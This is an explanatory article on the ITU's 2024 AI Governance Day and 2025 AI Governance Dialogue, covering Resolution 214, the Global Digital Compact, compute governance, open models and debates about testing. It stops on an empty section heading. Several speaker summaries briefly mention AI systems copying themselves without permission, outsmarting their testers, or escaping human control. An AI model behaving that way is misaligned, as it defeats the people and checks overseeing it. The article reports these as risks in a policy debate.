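# The ITU's AI Governance Day and the UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva

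## The ITU, its AI summit and the UN's Global Digital Compact

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for digital technologies. It is based in Geneva and runs a yearly conference on artificial intelligence, the AI for Good Global Summit. Since 2024, three meetings on AI governance with easily confused names have taken place alongside or within the summit.

| Meeting | Date | Convener | Place in the summit week |
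|---|---|---|---|
| AI Governance Day | 29 May 2024 | ITU | The day before the summit opened |
| AI Governance Dialogue | 10 July 2025 | ITU | Part of the summit |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance ("the UN Global Dialogue") | 6 and 7 July 2026 | United Nations, under a General Assembly resolution | Beside the summit |

The first two are editions of the same ITU event. The UN General Assembly created the third in August 2025, and the UN Secretary-General invited the governments. The ITU helps to run it, which adds to the confusion. According to ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), the agency shares the secretariat with UNESCO, the UN body for education, science and culture, and with the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy. In a paper for a UN commission on science and technology, the ITU (2025) also used a confusingly similar phrase, "global dialogues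 on AI governance", for the meetings at its own summits.

### What the ITU can and cannot do

The ITU goes back to the telegraph agreements of the mid-nineteenth century and is older than the UN. It has 194 member states (193 at the time of AI Governance Day), and companies and universities can join its technical work. Every four years the member states hold a Plenipotentiary Conference, where they elect the agency's leaders and decide what it should work on.

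The ITU's members negotiate two binding treaties on telecommunications. The Radio Regulations cover the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits, and the International Telecommunication Regulations cover telecommunication services between countries. Nothing like them exists for AI, where the ITU can instead agree technical standards, bring people together and train officials.

A technical standard is an agreed specification for how a product or process should work, or for how to test it. For example, a video filmed on one company's phone plays on another's because both makers follow the same published compression format. The ITU calls its standards "Recommendations", and they are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Manufacturers often follow them anyway, because a device that cannot connect to the network does not sell. That commercial pressure is much weaker for AI safety,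 because a chatbot would work just as well for most paying customers if its developer ignored a standard on testing for dangerous capabilities.

The ITU's count of its AI standards has grown quickly. In *Welcome address*, her speech at AI Governance Day, Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin (2024) put it at over 200. By 2025 the agency was citing more than 470. Both totals include drafts, and the ITU's 2026 report also counts "related publications", so the number is a poor measure of finished standards. Much of the work concerns AI in telecommunications, including machine learning in 5G networks, automated monitoring of the radio spectrum, and the prediction of speech quality on calls. Newer projects extend beyond telecommunications. One group is drafting standards on security threats to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and on verifying an agent's identity, and another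 has produced a method for assessing the environmental impact of AI systems.

The ITU also trains officials in AI governance. This work is less visible, but it may be more useful than any declaration to a small ministry with no AI specialists. In October 2025 the ITU launched a course in Geneva with participants from 33 countries, and it has since repeated the course in Asia-Pacific, Africa and the Americas. Participants study cybersecurity, ethics and legal frameworks and draft five-year governance plans together. A separate Japanese-funded project trained 253 people from 16 member states in 2025.

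The ITU has no regulatory power over AI companies. It cannot license a model, inspect a data centre or fine a developer, and companies are not required to attend its meetings.

### Resolution 214, and the attempt to narrow it

The agency's AI work is based on Resolution 214, which the Plenipotentiary Conference adopted in Bucharest in 2022. It was the ITU's first resolution specifically on AI, according to Global Partners Digital's *Key takeaways from the 2022 ITU Plenipotentiary*. The five-page text, ITU's *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022), is modest. Member states resolved that the ITU should continue its work on AI as it relates to telecommunications, through studies, information-sharing and training, to make networks more efficient. It should also foster networks on which others can deploy AI. They told the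 Secretary-General to keep working with other UN agencies, for example through AI for Good, and to share advice with developing countries. The resolution does not contain the words "governance" or "regulation". In the preamble, the states acknowledge that other organisations, including UNESCO and the OECD, are already working on principles and guidelines for AI.

At least some of those who lobbied over the resolution wanted it to be narrow. USCIB, an American business association, had been wary of bringing AI into the ITU's programme at all, because it thought badly scoped policies could stifle innovation. It accepted a resolution about using AI to make telecommunications more efficient and more widely available because that fell within the agency's existing remit.

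The ITU's 2025 paper describes its programme of meetings on AI governance as "guided by" Resolution 214 and "amplified by" two General Assembly resolutions of 2024. The United States led the first, which the Assembly adopted on 21 March, and China sponsored the second, adopted in July with American support, as Fortune (2024) reported. The July resolution urges rich countries to close the gap in AI with poorer ones. The ITU's own specialised conferences have since adopted a resolution on AI standards, in New Delhi in 2024, and another, proposed by Egypt, on technical help for developing countries (MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development* covers the negotiations). Only the March resolution and Resolution 214, which dates from 2022, were in place when AI Governance Day met. Within the ITU's own rules, the meeting relied on a generous reading of the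 instruction to cooperate with other UN agencies through AI for Good.

In 2026 the United States tried to rule out that reading. President Trump had already rejected international regulation of AI in his September speech to the General Assembly, where he also announced that his government would replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Digital Journal's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). Both ideas reappeared in a US proposal to amend Resolution 214, the tenth addendum to the country's *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026), which the ITU posted on 25 October, two weeks before the next Plenipotentiary Conference opened in Doha. The consultant Anthony Rutkowski reported in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution* that the proposal would swap the terms, delete references to shared concerns and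 prohibit ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics. Five other proposals on the same resolution, from African, European and Arab groups, from Australia, and from China, India and Viet Nam jointly, were more modest. Rutkowski also noted that the 2022 resolution grew out of a joint US and Canadian draft that was merged with a European one.

Whether the American text succeeded is not yet public. The conference closed on 27 November with 179 member states attending and 158 signing the Final Acts, which record its decisions. The ITU has restricted the provisional version to authorised users, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) lists AI among the subjects on which states reached consensus, and the announced priorities include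 AI standards for security and interoperability (the ability of different systems to work together). The ITU could have announced all this whether or not states had confined it to standards and barred it from governance. Members re-elected Bogdan-Martin, who took the agency into AI governance, with 164 of 173 votes, according to *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general* (Pham, 2026), but it is unclear what mandate she now has in that area.

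### A summit about applications

The ITU launched the AI for Good summit in 2017, originally to find practical uses of AI rather than to discuss rules. The uses were meant to support the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 2030 targets in areas such as poverty, health and climate. The ITU organises the event with other UN agencies, over 40 in 2024, and the Swiss government co-convenes it.

Much of the summit still looks like a technology fair. At the 2024 edition, on 30 and 31 May, exhibitors showed a powered exoskeleton that had enabled a tennis player with complete paraplegia to walk again, and a suitcase with cameras and sensors that steers blind travellers around obstacles. ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Snapshot 2024* (2024) records more than 5,000 people attending in person, from 147 countries. Attendance has since grown, though the latest total is not directly comparable because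 it includes a sister forum. eTrade for all's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* (2026) reports over 12,000 participants from 177 countries across the two events in July 2026.

The ITU held its first AI Governance Day in 2024. Bogdan-Martin explained that the risks of AI, not its benefits, "keep us all awake at night". Governments had been rushing to draft frameworks since ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. She also cited a survey in which 85 per cent of ITU members had no AI regulations or policies in place, though she did not say how many had replied. The ITU had reason to act because its members are mostly developing countries, and the states without rules were largely absent from the talks where others were writing them.

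The ITU also had an institutional reason, which it stated openly. At a press briefing before the summit, reported in the ITU News article *Moving AI governance from principles to practice*, Bogdan-Martin said that those behind the governance efforts so far all believed in technical standards. The article calls standards a prerequisite for "guardrails", the limits meant to keep AI systems safe. If so, a standards body such as the ITU belongs at the centre of AI governance.

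Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who spoke at the same briefing, wanted standards to require much more than any ITU standard ever has. He called for mathematical proof that a system will not cross certain red lines, such as copying itself without permission or hacking critical infrastructure. He also complained of a severe lack of enforceable ways to stop people building unsafe systems. The ITU could in principle publish a standard of the kind Russell described, but developers would not have to comply unless a government made it law.

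### The institutions around it

Bogdan-Martin's model for governing AI was the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN conference on the internet and development that met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. Unusually for a UN summit, companies, engineers and civil society groups took part alongside governments, an arrangement known as multistakeholder. Delegates agreed on a set of "action lines" on subjects such as infrastructure, skills, security and ethics, and UN agencies divided up the work. The summit led to two annual gatherings: the WSIS Forum, which now meets in the same week as the AI summit, and the Internet Governance Forum.

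She argued in 2024 that governments took steps towards governing the internet in the early 2000s even though nobody knew its full potential. That is a fair answer to anyone who would wait until AI is better understood. But when governments set up the Internet Governance Forum, they gave it no oversight function and made its process non-binding. It has met for two decades as a place to exchange views. An AI process on the same pattern would be open to everyone but would decide very little.

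Two other bodies within the UN were working on AI by the time of AI Governance Day. One of them, the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, coordinates the UN's own organisations, over 60 of them by March 2026. The ITU and UNESCO have co-led it since 2021, and governments are not members. The group has produced ethical principles for the UN's own use of AI, a white paper on governance, and an online directory of more than 800 AI projects across the UN system.

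In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed a temporary group of outside experts, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, to recommend how the world should govern AI. In an early presentation obtained by Devex, the group called for a global AI fund with $10 billion in start-up money and a "small, agile" AI office inside the UN secretariat. The group published its final report in September 2024, days before governments adopted the Global Digital Compact. It recommended, among other things, an international scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue alongside existing UN meetings, both of which are in the Compact.

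### What governments promised in the Compact

The Global Digital Compact is an agreement on digital cooperation that UN member states adopted on 22 September 2024 at the Summit of the Future in New York. It is an annex to a longer declaration, the Pact for the Future. The compact covers internet access, the digital economy, online safety and data, and the last of its five objectives is about AI.

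Under that objective, governments made two commitments directly relevant to the Geneva meetings. They would establish an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI within the UN, with members from many disciplines and all regions, to make evidence-based assessments of AI's impacts, risks and opportunities. They would also start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and other stakeholders, held alongside existing UN conferences and meetings. They asked the President of the General Assembly to appoint two countries, one developed and one developing, to steer negotiations over how the panel and the dialogue would work. They also called on standards bodies to cooperate and asked the Secretary-General for voluntary financing options for AI training and capacity in poorer countries. They asked him to take the Advisory Body's proposed fund into account, but did not commit to creating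 it.

States adopted the Compact by General Assembly resolution, not as a treaty to be signed and ratified, so "we commit" is a political promise, and the text places no legal duty on AI companies. The promises about the panel and the dialogue were easier to keep than most because the Assembly could carry them out itself by passing another resolution, which it did eleven months later.

The phrase about existing meetings also meant that governments didn't have to create a new standing conference, but the dialogue would need a host event, and the ITU had one to offer. Its 2025 paper quotes the outcome documents of that year's WSIS event in Geneva, which describe the WSIS Forum, the Internet Governance Forum and the AI for Good summit as "ideal platforms" for putting the Compact into effect.

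Of the three Geneva meetings, only the UN Global Dialogue of July 2026 carries out the commitment that governments made in New York when they adopted the Compact. AI Governance Day took place almost four months before the Compact was adopted. In its account of the day, *AI Governance Day*, the ITU presented the inter-agency group's studies and guidelines as contributions to the Compact, which was due that September. The ITU convened the AI Governance Dialogue of July 2025 as part of its own summit, after the Compact was adopted but before the Assembly had created the dialogue promised in it.

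## AI Governance Day, 29 May 2024

The ITU subtitled its first AI Governance Day "From Principles to Implementation". Governments and companies had already endorsed many statements in favour of safe and fair AI, and the organisers wanted to discuss how to put them into practice. Participants did not negotiate a declaration. The main product was the ITU's *AI Governance Day 2024 Report* (2024), an account of the discussions. It carries a disclaimer that its findings do not necessarily reflect the views of the ITU or its members.

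### A closed morning and a public afternoon

About 200 ministers, regulators, UN officials, executives, academics and campaigners attended the morning session. People could attend by invitation or by buying a "Leaders Pass". Before the event, ITU (2024) had announced that ministers and regulators from over 70 governments would attend, nearly half of them from developing countries. The report does not include the number of governments that came, and the ITU referred readers to the summit's website for the list of participants.

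The morning ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. ITU staff seated participants at 20 tables of ten, mixing regions and genders, and gave each table an expert adviser and a note-taker. Each table discussed one of three questions: what AI governance looks like and how it will evolve, how to implement it, and how to ensure inclusion and trust. Participants also filled in cards with points they found useful or new, and the ITU worked about 150 of these cards into the report.

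Ministers could speak freely in this format, but the record is hard to use. The summaries of the table discussions are long lists of unattributed suggestions, ranging from AI lessons in schools to a tax on computing power. A reader cannot tell whether a suggestion had the support of ten ministers or came from one person.

About two weeks before the event, the ITU sent participants briefing notes prepared with outside experts, and it later merged them into the report. The report's most developed arguments, on the weakness of monitoring tools and on computing power, come from these notes rather than the discussions. The report does not record how many participants agreed with them.

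The organisers polled the room at the start and end of the morning on ten statements, five about AI in general and five about its governance. The poll was the only part of the day designed to show whether the discussion had any effect. The programme included the question of whether opinions had changed, but the ITU published the results only as charts, without giving averages in the text or saying whether opinions had moved.

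The afternoon was public and live-streamed. Ministers from Namibia, Colombia and Bangladesh reported on the morning, and officials from the Council of Europe, the European Commission, the United States, China, Japan and South Korea presented their own approaches. Bogdan-Martin drew three lessons from the morning, which the ITU listed as technical standards, UN values such as human rights, and training for poorer countries. The ITU had already named standards and training as subjects for the day in its press release, and both are core ITU work, so their inclusion is not surprising.

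### How many countries had no rules

Bogdan-Martin's figure of 85 per cent without AI regulations or policies covered only the member states that had responded to the ITU's survey. An ITU document prepared that month for its governing Council records responses to an "AI Landscape Survey" from 69 of the 193 members, 12 of them developed countries and 57 developing. She called her source a "landscaping survey", so it was almost certainly the same one. If so, about 59 governments had reported having no AI regulations or policies, and the survey has no data on the 124 that did not reply.

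The answers may also have been out of date. *Artificial Intelligence Landscape Survey* (Bogdan-Martin, 2023) requested replies by 13 October 2023, seven months before the meeting. The report's list of national initiatives includes entries for France, Japan and Kenya dated April 2024.

In its summary of the summit, the ITU dropped the figure's qualifier, applying the 85 per cent to its member states as a whole, and changed the survey's date to early 2024. Digital Watch's *Urgent need for AI regulation highlighted at global conference* then reported that only 15 per cent of all 194 members had begun developing policies. The survey supports neither claim. It shows that about three in ten members had no rules when they replied, and the true share could be much higher. In *Artificial Intelligence Landscape Survey 2025* (2025), Bogdan-Martin asked members new questions, including about their computing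 infrastructure and training needs, with replies due in January 2026.

Many governments had more basic problems than the lack of a law. In the notes on inclusion, the ITU pointed out that a third of the world's population was still offline and that many countries affected by AI were not part of the talks on governing it. Some feared that foreign suppliers would take much of the economic value, and that models trained mainly on English text would work poorly in other languages.

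### Rules that inspectors cannot check

People often complain that laws lag behind AI. The ITU added that the tools for checking AI systems lag behind the laws. A parliament can therefore pass a requirement that no inspector knows how to verify. The ITU called the combination of these two lags the "AI governance paradox". *Key findings on the state of global AI Governance* (Scholl, 2024) calls it a gap, which is the better word.

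The briefing notes give examples from every stage of an AI system's life. Developers had no agreed way to define fairness and build it into a system, and no robust way to protect privacy in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. People could not easily find out whether a company had trained a model on their data, or how the data had affected it. There were no reliable tests of a model's safety. Companies found it hard to protect a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, from theft. Once a model was in use, people could get around the limits on its outputs, and AI-generated content was difficult to detect, especially without a watermark (a signal embedded to mark its origin).

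Better tools would not solve all of this. What counts as fair is partly a choice about values, which a legislature could make without waiting for engineers. People often don't know whether a model was trained on their data because the developer has not told them, and a disclosure rule would help. Safety testing is harder to address by law, because requiring models to pass a test achieves little if a dangerous model can pass it.

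Participants at the tables wanted independent bodies to certify AI systems, but those bodies would need the tests that were missing. Their suggestions on privacy were more practical. They included differential privacy, which adds statistical noise so that nobody can recover an individual's record, and federated learning, in which a model learns from data that stays on its owners' machines.

### The case for compute governance

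Compute governance means rules on the computing power used to train and run AI systems. According to the ITU's briefing notes, its main attraction is that regulators can detect and measure computing power. Training a leading model takes months on specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity. Data and algorithms are much harder for a government to count. A single answer from a trained model needs little computing power, but large companies handle millions of queries a day, and most of the computing power available for AI goes into running models.

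The notes suggest using cloud providers, the companies that rent out this computing power, as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers. If a company rented enough chips to train one of the most advanced models, its provider would secure the system against theft and attack, keep records for regulators, verify what the customer was doing, and enforce the rules, for instance by cutting off access. The report's sources include *Governing Through the Cloud*, a March 2024 white paper on this role for providers. Its authors include Lennart Heim, who advised the ITU on the subject, and Robert Trager, the Oxford professor who moderated the day.

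States could use the same approach to check on one another. A government might show that nearly all of its AI computing power had gone to uses consistent with an agreement, leaving too little for a secret project. Privacy-enhancing technologies could in principle let it do so without revealing the data or the models.

The notes recommend computing power because it is easy to measure, yet they also list it among the areas where tools lag behind the law, since methods for verifying whether someone is training a large model were only beginning to appear. It is much easier to count chips than to find out what they are being used for. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report their largest training runs, but relied on them to come forward. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

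The notes also acknowledge that the method suits only large-scale training, because many smaller models run on ordinary hardware that no cloud provider oversees. They call for international cooperation because developers could move to countries with weaker supervision. They do not address the conflict of interest that arises because some of the providers they name, including Google, Microsoft and Meta, also develop AI. Google, for example, could end up inspecting its own work and that of its competitors.

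For many developing countries, the more urgent problem was getting computing power at all. Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, spoke in the afternoon about the high cost of cloud computing and the lack of powerful computers in the global South. The report uses "compute governance" to cover fair access and energy use as well as control over dangerous training. These aims can conflict. A rule that makes providers check every large customer adds costs and paperwork, which may be harder for a university in a poor country to bear than for a large company.

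### When is a system safe enough to release?

Thomas Schneider, the Swiss official who chaired the Council of Europe's committee on AI, opposed regulating AI as a single thing. He compared AI to engines, saying that governments regulate the drivers and the roads and protect the people affected, so the rules depend on how an engine is used. The analogy fits aircraft less well, because regulators certify the machine itself, including its engines. Twelve days before the event, the Council had adopted a treaty that applies existing protections for human rights, democracy and the rule of law to AI.

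Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who had called for mathematical proof of safety, argued for strict rules by comparing AI to aircraft. A manufacturer needs an airworthiness certificate before it can sell a plane, just as a new medicine must go through clinical trials, and he wanted AI developers to prove safety before sale too. He also warned them that the Chernobyl accident had wiped out the global nuclear industry. That is an overstatement, since many countries still run reactors, but the accident did hurt companies that had nothing to do with it.

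Russell accepted that current models are hard to certify because their inner workings are opaque. He argued that people cannot write down a complete and correct objective for an AI system, and that training language models to imitate humans is worse still. His own research is on "assistance games", in which the designer leaves the system uncertain about what people want so that it has a reason to ask them and to let them correct it. He was cautiously optimistic, but he described a race between learning to control AI and building systems with general, human-level abilities.

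Lane Dilg, OpenAI's head of strategic partnerships, defended releasing models in stages. The company uses feedback from each stage to prepare for the next. She also cited OpenAI's technical evaluations, its new safety and security committee, and its use of a standard that records where an image came from.

Like staged release, clinical trials collect evidence step by step and expose a few people before many. But a regulator outside the company can stop a drug trial from moving to its next stage, whereas under the policy Dilg described, OpenAI decides for itself whether to proceed. Staged release may well reveal problems that no laboratory test would find, but it does not replace an outside check.

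Rumman Chowdhury, who ran the AI-testing organisation Humane Intelligence, wanted evidence about how people use AI. She told organisations to look at specific applications, and at the institutions and rules around a model as well as the model itself. She also doubted that existing tests could establish much. A model may give different answers to the same question, which makes consistent testing difficult. In red teaming, outsiders try to make a system misbehave, but nobody knows how many people that takes or when they have done enough. These limits are a problem both for Russell's proposal, under which a regulator needs to know what would count as proof, and for OpenAI, which has to decide when a model is ready for the next stage.

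In an earlier panel, officials from developing countries discussed AI safety institutes, the government bodies that Britain, the United States and Japan had recently set up to study and test advanced models. Emma Theofelus, Namibia's minister of information and communication technology, objected to the name because it "already presumes that there's some threat". She thought a country with few resources would do better to give the work to existing institutions. She did not dismiss the dangers of AI, and spoke in the same session about millions of cyberattacks on Namibia. Niraj Verma, an Indian telecommunications official, supported the institutes because they could provide guidelines for his country's many start-ups. Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025, for their own reasons.

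### Open models

The panel on open models struggled with the term "open source". In ordinary software, it means that anyone can read, change and share the code. AI companies often use it when they have published a model's weights but not its training data. Melinda Claybaugh of Meta described openness as a spectrum. Meta releases weights, keeps its training data private, and says it tests for risks during the process. Jim Zemlin, head of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, wanted a standard for what counts as an open language model.

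He also made the strongest case for openness. He estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of the code in modern computing systems is open source, and said large language models would not exist without open tools. Melike Yetken Krilla of Google cited her company's contributions, such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. But she favoured gradual release, with safety tests before any decision on how much to publish. Isabella Hampton of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, said open source was a tool that should be judged by its effects on transparency, competition and safety.

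The ITU reported a consensus in favour of balance, which is easy to agree on in general terms. Its briefing notes had raised a harder problem, which is that a developer who finds a dangerous flaw in a published model cannot recall the copies or make their owners install a fix. Google can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, whereas Meta cannot withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. This difference justifies more testing before release for models that could do serious harm, but it is a weak reason to restrict the many open models that could not.

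The panellists also differed on regulation. Zemlin wanted the burden to fall "upstream", on those best equipped to carry it. That would protect a small firm adapting someone else's model but probably mean more duties for companies such as Meta. Claybaugh asked lawmakers to avoid blanket rules.

### A new agency or the existing ones?

One suggestion from the tables was an international AI governance agency, advised by experts and citizens. The report mentions it in half a line, without describing the agency's powers, funding or membership. When Theofelus reported on the morning's discussions to the public session, she said instead that governments could build on the institutions they already had.

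Her answer suited the ITU, which had just led a UN white paper with UNESCO. According to the ITU, the paper identified over 50 existing instruments that governments could apply or extend to AI. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, argued that AI was moving too fast to wait for treaties. That is a good argument for using existing rules now, but it does not show that they are enough. An instrument written for another purpose may not give anyone the power to inspect an AI developer.

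Before the table discussions began, participants had also heard by video link from Carme Artigas, co-chair of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, which was holding its last meeting in Singapore. She said the group had held more than 40 consultations with over 1,000 experts. She wanted reliable scientific information for policymakers, a regular dialogue to connect existing efforts, and cooperation on standards. She also called for support for poorer countries, shared funds and computing power, and a body to coordinate the work. She did not propose an agency with authority over companies. Governments wrote the scientific panel and the dialogue into the Global Digital Compact that September, so the UN's approach was much closer to Theofelus's position than to the table's proposal.

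### Standards, and what came after the Day

The last major panel brought together the heads of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) with the ITU's director of standards. The three bodies have a partnership, the World Standards Cooperation, through which they try to avoid duplicating one another's work. Sergio Mujica of ISO said that people use words such as "advanced AI" and "risk" to mean different things, and that agreeing on definitions was already progress. He also promoted a new AI management standard, which helps organisations assign responsibilities and deal with risks. A company can follow the standard carefully and still release an unsafe model. When the moderator, an ITU official, asked whether the partnership was coordinating AI standards effectively, all three panellists said yes, though they were judging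 their own organisations' work.

Several announcements that people might credit to AI Governance Day belong to the wider summit. Bogdan-Martin said in her opening keynote on 30 May that the ITU, ISO and IEC had committed the day before to a unified framework for AI standards (*AI for Good Global Summit 2024*, 2024), but the ITU's report places the three organisations' announcements at the summit, after the Day. Either way, the commitment came from the standards bodies, and nothing in the report suggests that the morning's participants negotiated or approved it.

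At the summit, the three organisations also announced joint work on standards for watermarking, for verifying images, sound and video, and for detecting deepfakes. The ITU had already told its Council about this collaboration on 6 May, and one of its technical groups was already drafting a standard on authenticating content. A third announcement was the AI for Good Impact Initiative, a programme to fund and spread useful applications of AI, with just over $2 million in commitments.

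ITU members adopted their resolution on AI standards in New Delhi that October, which the ITU took as recognition of its role. But the unified framework was meant to make AI standards more coherent, so it should be judged by whether companies and regulators can now find and apply the right standard more easily.

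## The AI Governance Dialogue, 10 July 2025

The ITU held its second governance meeting on 10 July 2025 under a new name, the AI Governance Dialogue. The programme in Digital Watch's *AI for Good Global Summit 2025* (2025) still listed an "AI Governance Day". In her foreword to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), Bogdan-Martin called the meeting the "second annual AI Governance Dialogue", although the first was called AI Governance Day.

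The meeting also moved from the day before the summit to the third of the summit's four days. It now had two co-chairs: Majed Al Mesmar, who runs the telecommunications regulator of the United Arab Emirates, and Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI. They issued a statement of conclusions in their own names, whereas in 2024 the ITU had written up the discussions itself, under a disclaimer.

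### The week's attendance and the lunch

The ITU (2025) counted over 11,000 participants from 169 countries across the whole week, including those at a separate WSIS conference at the same venue. Al Mesmar and Bouverot (2025), in *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*, wrote that ministers had joined "more than ten thousand stakeholders" to discuss responsible AI, as though everyone at the summit had attended the Dialogue. In Digital Watch's transcript of the final session, *Closing remarks* (2025), Bouverot speaks of more than 350 participants from over 170 countries. She may have combined the number of people in the hall with the number of countries represented at the summit.

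The closest equivalent to the 2024 morning session was a two-hour lunch for 200 invited guests, whom the organisers again seated at 20 tables, according to Vatican City State's *The President of the Governorate at the AI Governance Day*. The ITU's published guest list names ministers and regulators from dozens of countries, including officials from the United States, China and Russia. OpenAI, Microsoft, Huawei and several AI safety institutes sent people, but Google, Meta and Anthropic are not on the list.

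Bogdan-Martin told the afternoon audience that one government representative had asked the others at his table for support. She took this as a sign that dialogue can lead to "real cooperation and concrete action". She didn't say what he needed or whether anyone agreed to help. The summary in Digital Watch's *AI Governance Dialogue* (2025) mentions "concrete offers of assistance", but the transcript of her speech doesn't include any.

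About 100 of the guests answered a live poll in which the ITU asked how they felt about AI's future and its impact on humanity, how their outlook had changed in a year, and which single word described it. The ITU published the answers as graphics, with no figures or commentary in the text. Unlike the 2024 poll, which covered governance, this one covered only the guests' mood.

### Do companies want rules?

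The longest public session was a 45-minute one in the afternoon on how to make AI governance "fit for purpose". Speakers had begun discussing that problem in the morning, when Robert Trager asked four panellists to name the greatest obstacle to turning principles into policy.

George Papandreou, a former prime minister of Greece, raised several concerns, including rivalry between states and the concentration of wealth and power in technology companies that, he said, do not like regulation. By contrast, Artemis Seaford, head of AI safety at the voice-generation company ElevenLabs, said that companies want clear rules and that start-ups in particular suffer when rules are unpredictable or vary between countries, according to the summary in Digital Watch's *Laying the foundations for AI governance* (2025). Both could be right, since a company may want a single clear rule on deepfakes and still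 lobby against expensive safety tests. Seaford distinguished well-defined problems such as scams, where industry mainly needs to know who is responsible, from uncertain ones such as threats to human survival, where it is unclear what a rule should require.

Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought the main obstacle was fragmentation, since even researchers disagree about the right approach. She and others had proposed basing AI policy on scientific evidence, which could give rival governments a common language. But it is hard to decide what to do before the evidence arrives. In the panel on advanced AI, recorded in Digital Watch's *From principles to practice* (2025), Chris Meserole described risks that could appear suddenly and at extreme scale, with the harm visible only when it is too late to act. His examples were AI that helps with biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks,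 or that carries out research and development on its own.

Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and his preferred answer was the "frontier AI framework", a company's own plan for identifying and managing intolerable risks. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, about 15 companies had promised to write one. These plans were voluntary at the time, but The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) notes that California has required large developers to publish theirs since January 2026.

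Members of the same panel disagreed about which harms should come first. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, listed misuse, accidents, loss of human control, and society-wide effects such as job losses. He wanted precautions against catastrophes even where their probability is low or unknown. Udbhav Tiwari of the messaging service Signal argued that harms already happening to real people matter just as much. His example was Microsoft's Recall, a feature that takes regular screenshots of a user's screen. Signal responded by blocking screenshots of its own app. Tiwari said existing laws and voluntary commitments had not stopped Microsoft from deploying Recall. His example is a good argument for enforcing privacy rules, but it doesn't weaken the case for precautions against the risks Tse listed. Some of those risks, such as chatbots giving wrong medical advice,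 were also present-day harms.

### What testing can show

The sharpest disagreement was over whether anyone can test an AI system well enough to trust it. Boulbaba Ben Amor of Inception, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, wanted more benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). He said that developers mostly test models, but people use products built on those models, and a product for hospitals needs different tests from one for schools or banks. He also wanted methods for testing AI agents.

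Rachel Adams, who runs the Africa-based Global Center on AI Governance, asked who writes the tests. The people who build a model often write its tests, and testing before release happens in a few rich places on behalf of everyone else. Systems fail differently in different parts of the world, so a model could pass every test in California and still give poor advice to a farmer in Malawi.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, doubted that more benchmarks would solve the problem. He called the science of controlling AI "mostly non-existent", according to the summary in Digital Watch's *Can we test for trust?* (2025). A system smarter than its testers could do something they didn't anticipate, and nobody knows how to test for a fault they have never seen. This is a serious objection to treating a passed test as proof that a very capable system is safe. It matters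 much less for the products Ben Amor had in mind, because hospitals already know many of the mistakes they need to catch.

Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, took a position between the two. He said that current tests are meant to detect when a model acquires a dangerous capability, such as helping someone to build a weapon, and do not show that the model is safe or reliable. Companies use similar tests under different names, without a shared standard. If he was right, a regulator could use the tests to identify dangerous capabilities but could not certify a model as safe because it passed them.

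The ITU had also held a workshop on testing that week, partly to find gaps in current methods, according to the ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*. Trager told the panel that participants in the week's discussions had considered setting up an ongoing group to take research through "pre-standardization" to a formal standard. A speaker on the next panel said that formal standards typically take four to five years to develop, according to Digital Watch's summary. At that pace, a test designed for the chatbots of 2025 would become a standard around 2030.

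### The AI divide

In the afternoon, officials from four countries and Lacina Kone, the head of Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments and companies, discussed how poorer countries could benefit from AI. Kone began with the 2.6 billion people who are not connected to the internet. "AI sits on the broadband," he said. But he thought missing networks were the smaller part of the problem, according to Digital Watch's *What policy levers can bridge the AI divide?* (2025). Many people live within reach of a network but don't use it because they cannot afford it, lack a device or skills, or find nothing in their own language. Hubert Vargas Picado, Costa Rica's vice-minister for technology, described a similar gap in his country, which has 85 per cent coverage but much lower use of AI.

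Kone was also concerned about language. Africa has over 2,000 languages, and he said that Africans had to train models in them or they would be "riding in someone else's future". Smart Africa had set up an AI council that April, with eight members from companies and seven from governments, to work on computing power, data, algorithms and governance. Zimbabwe's minister, Tatenda Mavetera, also wanted local solutions, and said her country had just completed an AI strategy. Jūratė Šovienė, Lithuania's telecommunications regulator, suggested "sandboxes", in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision. Lithuania had already used them for financial technology.

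Estonia's president, Alar Karis, said that Estonian government institutions were using about 200 AI applications, according to Digital Watch. Citizens can see when and how officials access their personal data, and a public register describes how the government uses algorithms. Estonia was also giving 20,000 students and teachers free AI learning tools, and was designing the programme to avoid the harm that careless chatbot use can do to people's thinking.

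Estonia is bound by the EU's AI Act, which Karis called a global model for responsible regulation. But internationally he supported only "non-binding global principles", according to the official text the ITU published. This was realistic, because there is no global legislature and the United States and China were unlikely to accept European rules. Still, the most prominent head of state at the Dialogue, whose country benefits from binding rules, did not ask for international ones.

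### "More than 100" countries without a voice

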